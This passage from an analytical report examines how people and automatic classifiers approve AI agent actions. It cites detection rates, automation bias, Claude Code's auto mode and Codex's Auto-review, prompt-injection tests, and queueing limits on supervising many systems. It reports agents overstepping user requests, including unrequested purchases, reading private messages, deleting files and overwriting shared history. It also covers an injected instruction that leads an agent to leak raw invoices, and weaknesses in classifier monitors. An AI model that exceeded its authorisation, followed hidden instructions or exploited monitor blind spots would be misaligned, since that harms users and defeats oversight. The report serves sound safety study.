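Two independent experiments found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The table shows the groups that judged every action from a short description.

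| Study | Reviewers | Bad actions | Detection rate | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

The difference is probably due partly to how often dangerous requests appear. Someone who has just refused two requests is watching for a third, while a tester who has approved 40 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. Real work is closer to Anthropic's conditions in this respect. But the studies also differ in the reviewers, the wording of the prompts and the kind of harm, so we can't tell from them how much the frequency of dangerous requests matters.

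The experiments also define a miss differently. Of Yan's 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many participants may have welcomed it. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach. A company can't safely take the value of *d* for its own approval rule from any of these experiments.

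### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise agents in ordinary use, drawing on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks something or the user stops it.

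Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. That figure has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, since most turns may need no intervention.

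The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing the prompt. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt to stop it, so her interruptions could double without her catching anything more. Most interruptions also don't concern danger. According to Anthropic's classification, which Claude carried out, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

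People were involved in some way in 87% of the other companies' agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code. This fell to 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Anthropic could also have missed reviews that took place outside its own systems. If the difference is real, people supervise work less closely when it is harder to check afterwards.

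*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, tested whether those who delegate more compensate with other precautions. It compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. More autonomy was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations tested. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey didn't measure how well they monitored running agents. But it gives no support to the idea that experienced users replace approval with something equally protective.

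Even well-targeted interruption can't replace approval for an action that takes effect at once, like the deletion at PocketOS. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the almost one million actions in its sample as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

### Accepting work that looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a reviewer on her first prompt of the day. It may help explain why testers at the start of a session missed five out of six dangerous commands. Seeing a proposed answer before forming a view contributes to the bias, because reviewers tend to drift towards that answer.

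*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reviewers depend on visible signs of failure. Each of 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified code that failed the checks but often missed defects in code that passed, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

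Repeated success encourages people to check an AI system's work less closely. One of 12 people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking a system's work closely until it had proved itself, then leaving it to work. Another began checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers likewise described spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

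More information about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three tasks at once and could read a written record of every step. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant was ordering food and read in the record that the agent had put three items in the basket. She believed it, but the basket contained two.

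Skill in reviewing code may not carry over to reviewing an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Finished code may show no trace of a command that read a password file, so a careful code review can miss it.

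Warnings may not help much either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. The survey suggests that a company can't rely on awareness alone, but it isn't evidence that warnings make people careless.

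Automation bias also limits the benefit of combining a person with a machine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The benefit also depends heavily on who can overrule whom. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval from both the person and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. If the testers could instead have released commands that the automatic reviewer had blocked, and had given the same answers, they would have released 800 of the 937. People would presumably look harder at a command if they saw that a reviewer had blocked it, but the experiment didn't test this.

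### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires. Nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so a person has to judge its actions while it works. She must follow its plan, tool choices and intermediate results, which appear faster than she can read them, while pursuing her own goal. Most of the decisions are routine, so she falls back on quick habits and finds it hard to switch to careful analysis when an unusual case arrives.

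The longer-term part of the argument comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state. Yet she has to take over when the system fails, which is when the work is likely to be hardest. Mitchell and her co-authors add that beginners may never acquire the skill. A clerk who has only approved refunds proposed by an assistant may not know what a fraudulent return looks like.

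They also warn of a feedback loop, though they have not measured it in any deployed system. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their decisions can reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder for the next reviewer to scrutinise.

Anthropic's experiment and the interviews offer some evidence that attention lapses during a session. The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents is weaker. Mitchell and her co-authors cite users' own accounts and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models, but neither measures how well people catch an agent's errors. Fatigue can also make reviewers flag too much. The radiologists in the mammogram study wrongly flagged more healthy cases as the morning went on.

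People may not adapt to supervising agents as they did to using search engines, because learning needs feedback. A user who follows a bad search result often finds out, but a developer who lets an agent read a file of passwords may never see a consequence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gives a different reason: a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that she must authorise. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

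Mitchell and her co-authors argue that better explanations and records are necessary but may not solve the problem, because explanations can themselves be wrong or steer the reader's judgement. The last of the Microsoft studies supports this argument. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

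A more fundamental objection is that better models will need less supervision. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that nobody has demonstrated models reliable enough to do without it, and that training on degraded human approvals won't produce them. But harm can fall even as oversight gets worse. Suppose one action in 200 is wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so one action in 1,000 does damage. If a later model makes one error in 2,000 actions and the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, the rate of damaging actions falls by more than half. The company may still be worse off if the remaining errors are much larger, or if it relies on the reviewer to catch the worst ones.

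### Asking less often

The simplest fix is to show people fewer prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, though, shorter sessions could at best have kept detection near 17%, even if approval fatigue caused the whole decline.

Yan's experiment partly tests whether people judge requests better when they see fewer of them. For one group of 44 people, a model approved eight of the day's 18 actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered every prompt. They also spent less time, averaging 120 seconds instead of 142. The results show that filtering out harmless requests doesn't automatically improve people's judgement of the rest. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer prompts would help over a full day.

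Letting users write their own rules worked less well. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for when the assistant wanted to spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. Each rule always allowed the action, never allowed it or made the assistant ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study can't establish the reason, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others.

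Software could also learn from past approvals which prompts to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A system that learns from a tired engineer's clicks would permanently allow actions she approved carelessly. The paper also recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, if an engineer refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may soon ask to empty it instead.

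### Showing plans and consequences

Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, at a point when changing course is easy. The evidence that it helps people detect errors is weak. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of an agent's finished work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

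*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that showing the plan beside the agent's live actions forced people to divide their attention between the two. Plan review is safer if software blocks actions outside the approved plan, so that the reviewer doesn't have to check every step against it.

A permission prompt can also show what an action would do. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, with 20 volunteers for each.

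| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

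Most of the improvement came with the extra information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. It also relied on software to trace where the file came from, which detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements could easily overlook the violations the software misses.

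Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers refused each kind at the same rates, replacing the short description with the fullest display would lead them to refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. They would also spend nearly five more hours on every 1,000 prompts. Reviewers would probably refuse less often if unsafe requests were rare, but the extra refusals and time are still a good reason to reserve the fullest display for risky actions.

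Developers may benefit from a simpler form of the same idea, which is to inspect line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The comparisons may not be the cause, since careful people may be more likely both to inspect code changes and to scrutinise actions.

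### Planted errors, rotation and practice

Planting known errors among real proposals is the only fix that directly shows whether the other fixes are working, but it needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Combining results across a team gives a more precise figure and is less likely to make reviewers feel individually tested.

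Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making bad proposals less rare. If one in 1,000 real proposals is dangerous and the company plants ten more, a reviewer sees about 11 times as many dangerous proposals. The higher detection rates in experiments with frequent bad actions are consistent with this effect, but none of those experiments tested it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to suit what is measured. Staff may learn to recognise the planted cases without getting better at catching real errors.

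Breaks and rotation address fatigue, and Mitchell and her co-authors suggest using missed planted errors to decide when someone needs a rest. But a fresh reviewer lacks context. Someone who takes over just before the agent asks to send report.csv won't know about the instruction to send only totals, so they need a display that shows it. The experience of early testers in Anthropic's experiment suggests that being fresh is also far from enough.

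Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that reviewers preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. If clerks in the hypothetical shop handled 50 of its 1,000 daily refunds from scratch, at five minutes each, the shop would pay for about four hours of work a day. None of these studies measured how much practice reviewers need to remain able to catch an agent's errors.

The shop could get more from those four hours by having the assistant process the same 50 refunds separately and showing the clerk each of its answers only after she has recorded her own. She then can't follow its suggestion, and where the two disagree, someone can find out which was wrong. If both make the same error, it would still go unnoticed.

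## Automatic reviewers in place of approval prompts

Planted errors, rotation and practice all take reviewers' time, and even a careful reviewer may be in a meeting when the prompt appears. Some companies now let an automatic reviewer answer most prompts instead. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced as a preview in March. An update in July opened it to all users.

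### How auto mode checks an action

Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that the user's own narrow rules allow run immediately, and so do file reads and searches, which change nothing. Edits to files inside the project also skip review because the user can inspect and undo them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer, which is a classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

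The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. The slower second stage therefore delays only the actions that the first stage blocked. It can release those actions, but it can't stop one that the first stage allowed.

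When the reviewer refuses an action, it tells the agent to find a safer method and not to work around the block. The user can do something else in the meantime. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point, but according to Anthropic's November documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

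The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the contents because they may include hostile instructions. So if the agent asks to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the withheld material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The classifier missed the fewest of these when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

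### What fewer false alarms cost

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of cases: ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, real actions that had gone too far, and artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Real dangerous actions missed (52 cases) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
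| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a job with 500 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 42, compared with two for the full system. It would also reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, so the user would be answering prompts again before the job was half done. The full system would reach the limit after about 5,000 harmless actions.

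The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, adding the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms over 10,000 actions and lets through one more dangerous action. If each false alarm costs ten cents in wasted computing, the company saves $81, much less than a deleted database would cost. Under these assumptions, the first stage alone looks better for any valuable system.

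But this leaves out how users react. Someone who runs into 42 pointless blocks in a job may switch the checks off altogether. OpenAI made a similar choice for a model that reviews finished code, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms. Its reason was that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

The 17% is also very uncertain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. It also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. The classifier now runs on a newer model, so its current error rates may be higher or lower.

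### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a command that would delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't said that it may overwrite shared history. Similarly, a user who approves one deletion hasn't necessarily approved the next.

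Consent is harder to judge than danger because much of the danger is visible in the command, whereas consent depends on what the user meant. Deleting a branch of a project is right only if the user asked for it, so a list of dangerous commands can't determine whether to allow it. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage stopped, so the rise from 6.6% to 17% comes entirely from dangerous actions it released. These account for roughly five of the nine misses. Writing out its reasoning probably gives the classifier more opportunity to find something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

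The user knows best what she intends, so a short question about her intention may be more useful than a prompt to approve a command. However, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so she has fewer chances to make her wishes clear.

Under Anthropic's November documentation, an approval counts as consent only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) isn't enough unless the user also says which branch. An approval normally covers only one action. Users can also forbid things in conversation, but the prohibition may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

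### The evidence for making it the default

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that auto mode became the default on 14 August for Claude Code users on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default on every plan in the terminal and in VS Code. Anthropic justified the August decision by saying that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure the company tested. That evidence is hard to interpret, except for the experiment with 1,053 testers.

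Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

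Selection could explain much of this difference. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work in manual mode. Some manual mode users had also written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have reviewed some of the harmful actions.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, of which 63 did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

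Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, but the classifier also caught about half of those it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic never saw. The pilot compared two versions of the classifier on the same attacks, so differences between users can't explain the gain, but it didn't compare the classifier with human reviewers.

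Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". It doesn't explain how it calculated this or say whether anyone accepted the extra changes. Developers who already produced a lot of code, or whose jobs suited long unattended runs, had the most reason to switch to auto mode. Users might also have split the same work into more pull requests.

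One of Anthropic's customer examples is similarly ambiguous. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal from false alarms alone.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

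### Beyond coding

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It acknowledged that its published data came only from Claude Code. The results may not carry over to other apps, because a coding project usually has version control and tests, which offer no protection against sending an email to the wrong person.

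A chat can now also turn into agent work without the user choosing a different product. Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was merging its chatbot with Cowork, its agent for general office work, for Pro and Max customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026), every conversation begins as a chat, and Claude moves it to an isolated environment when a task requires running code or handling files. A user who opened a chat may therefore be supervising a semi-autonomous system before she has thought about what it may do without her. The isolation protects her computer, but not other people's inboxes if she has connected her email account.

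Anthropic still has people approve some actions. In its browser extension, users can choose to approve each action, and on some websites every action requires approval. Inc. Russia reports that the same classifier checks the actions of Claude Duet, an assistant for small-business owners that Anthropic introduced on 21 October. Duet also waits for the user's consent before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything. Even with consent, it can't trade securities or transfer money between accounts.

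### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and what it can reach on the network. Its automatic reviewer, Auto-review, checks an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. With manual approval, users would have had to answer requests for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

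OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a separate Codex agent that receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI shows its reviewer some of what Anthropic withholds. The extra information helps the reviewer check facts, such as where a job number came from, but also exposes it to the main agent's account of its own work and to any hostile text that agent has read. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

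Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. As with human reviewers, detection rates are more informative than this approval rate, but they depend heavily on the test.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions | 83% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 planted commands | 89% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 93% |
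| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 94.3% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of exceeding the user's request | 90.3% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and meant to take control of the agent. The two products were tested on different cases, so the table can't be used to rank them. The difference between 83% and 90.3% could also be due to chance, because Claude Code was tested on 52 cases and its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 92%.

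Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products by trying 72 prompt injections ten times each on both. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't among those tested. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

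The comparison provides little evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with no reviewer. The models' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of Claude Code's result. With full access (no sandbox or reviewer), Codex fell to 19.03% of the attacks, so the two protections together stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test doesn't separate their effects. Claude Code's rate of zero is also less precise than 720 attempts suggest, because the attempts were 72 different attacks repeated ten times each, and repetitions of the same attack are much alike. Zero successes in 72 attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%.

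Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers found cases where it approved actions it should have refused. It also can't detect harm an agent does inside the sandbox, and it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Whether software should replace the reviewer

One argument for replacing approval prompts with automatic reviewers is consistency. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's detection rate stayed the same however many prompts had come before. Automatic review also causes much less delay than human approval, because the system waits for a response from another machine rather than for a person to return to her desk.

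A cheap check is worth making much more often. Suppose again that one action in 200 is wrong, and that each automatic check costs two cents, including occasional retries after false alarms. A reviewer that catches 83% of wrong actions pays for itself when a mistake could lose more than about $5. That threshold was $1,250 for an engineer who catches 80% and costs $5 per prompt.

Many users weren't reviewing actions anyway. For those who had switched the checks off, a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. OpenAI's experience also suggests this. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files by mistake, most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. But Anthropic itself says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

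One argument against replacing approval prompts is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. By default, both companies use a reviewer from the same model family as the agent. If the agent takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, a similar model may well read it the same way. Trębacz and colleagues answer that the two have different jobs, since the agent is under pressure to finish the task and the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

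There is little direct evidence that automatic reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents they review. Vaughan (2026) cites data in which automatic reviewers left fewer comments on code written by an agent from the same product. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed errors, and reviewing finished code is a different task from approving an action. Most of the published detection rates couldn't reveal shared mistakes, because researchers wrote or generated the dangerous cases. Only the 52 real cases came from the agent's own misjudgements, and the classifier had its lowest detection rate on these.

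A reviewer also can't use knowledge that isn't in the record. An engineer might know that a supposed test server holds real orders, or that a colleague is about to demonstrate the product to a customer. Administrators can supply some of this knowledge by listing the company's trusted servers and services, but they can include only what they think of. Anthropic says that repeated refusals usually mean such information is missing. The engineer's knowledge, though, protects the company only if she reads the approval prompt.

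The last objection is that when the classifier allows an action, no person has considered that action, although someone chose the reviewer and its rules. That matters little for restarting a test server, but a higher detection rate can't justify automatically approving decisions that a person should make, such as stopping someone's benefit. Who is accountable for an automatically approved action is a separate question.

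Replacing human review with automatic review can also remove checks that other parts of the design rely on. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because someone can inspect the changes later. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) describes a product from November that lets an agent approve code changes too, where company policy permits. If a company uses both, there might be some changes that no person ever inspects.

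An organisation can also use both kinds of reviewer, with the classifier checking every action and a person checking the few with the most at stake. If one action in 200 is wrong and the classifier misses 17% of the wrong ones, about one in 1,200 of the actions it allows is wrong. If each prompt costs $5 and an engineer would catch 80% of the remaining errors, adding the engineer is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $7,300. A wrong change to a company's main database can easily cost more. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 5% of the dangerous commands the classifier had missed, and at that rate the threshold would be about $117,000.

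Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it has since given users back the decision to delete critical folders, such as their entire home folder. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier still judged these commands in September, but by November Claude Code in the terminal asked the user instead and refused the deletion if she didn't respond within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refused further deletions of this kind immediately until she sent a new message.

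## One person supervising many systems

An engineer who runs one coding agent may miss its approval prompt because she is in a meeting. If she runs ten, she may also miss a prompt because she is answering another agent. Companies save the most labour when one person supervises many systems, so they have a strong reason to assign more systems to each person.

### Neglect time and interaction time

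Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple estimate of how many systems one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. Neglect time is how long a system runs acceptably unattended, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Then

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of help, fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. While the first robot runs alone, the operator can help five others for four minutes each, and she returns to the first just as it needs her again.

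This works only if the robots need help one at a time. With six robots the operator has no free time, so when two need help at once, one has to wait. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around these averages, a robot waits nearly six minutes on average before its four minutes of help begin. About four of the six robots are running at any moment, compared with five if none had to wait.

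Switching between robots takes time too. If the operator needs a minute to work out what a robot was doing, each intervention takes five minutes and fan-out drops to five. The longer she attends to other robots, the more she has to catch up on when she returns to one. Doubling the neglect time may therefore add fewer robots than the formula predicts.

Hasty supervision also improves the formula's result. If the operator spends one minute on each intervention instead of four, fan-out rises from six to 21, even if she no longer understands what she is approving. Neglect time can also be misleading, because a robot stuck against a wall plainly needs help, but a coding agent can build on a wrong assumption for an hour while appearing to work well.

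### How a queue forms

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has its cars send requests for help to a pool of remote assistants instead of assigning each assistant a fixed set of cars. Delays then depend on how many requests arrive compared with how many the pool can answer.

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road and 70 assistants on duty. These totals resemble Waymo's, but the other figures are invented. Each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The 1,500 requests an hour create 12.5 hours of work, so on average 12.5 of the 70 assistants are busy and cars hardly ever wait.

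Now suppose something makes every car request help every 15 minutes. The assistants receive 12,000 requests an hour but can answer only 8,400, so the backlog initially grows by 60 a minute. Growth slows because waiting cars don't send new requests, and the backlog levels off with about 900 cars stopped at any moment, each for more than six minutes. It reaches half that number after about ten minutes.

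Requests could rise more than fivefold, to one per car every 21 minutes, before the assistants ran out of capacity. Cars would wait very little until shortly before that point. A manager who watched only the waiting times would therefore get almost no warning, and would do better to watch how many assistants are busy.

Because spare capacity is expensive, a manager who sees 57 of 70 assistants idle may want to cut the team. Fifteen could handle the ordinary load, but a 20% rise in requests would use all their time. Large surges are unlikely if cars need help independently of one another. The danger is a shared cause that affects every car on the same day, as with the shop's misread returns policy.

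### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car could request confirmation from a remote assistant that it should cross, and it waited until someone answered.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest,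 people had to retrieve the car.

The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar figure. Both seem to have counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so even the correct count doesn't measure the effect of the dark traffic signals alone.

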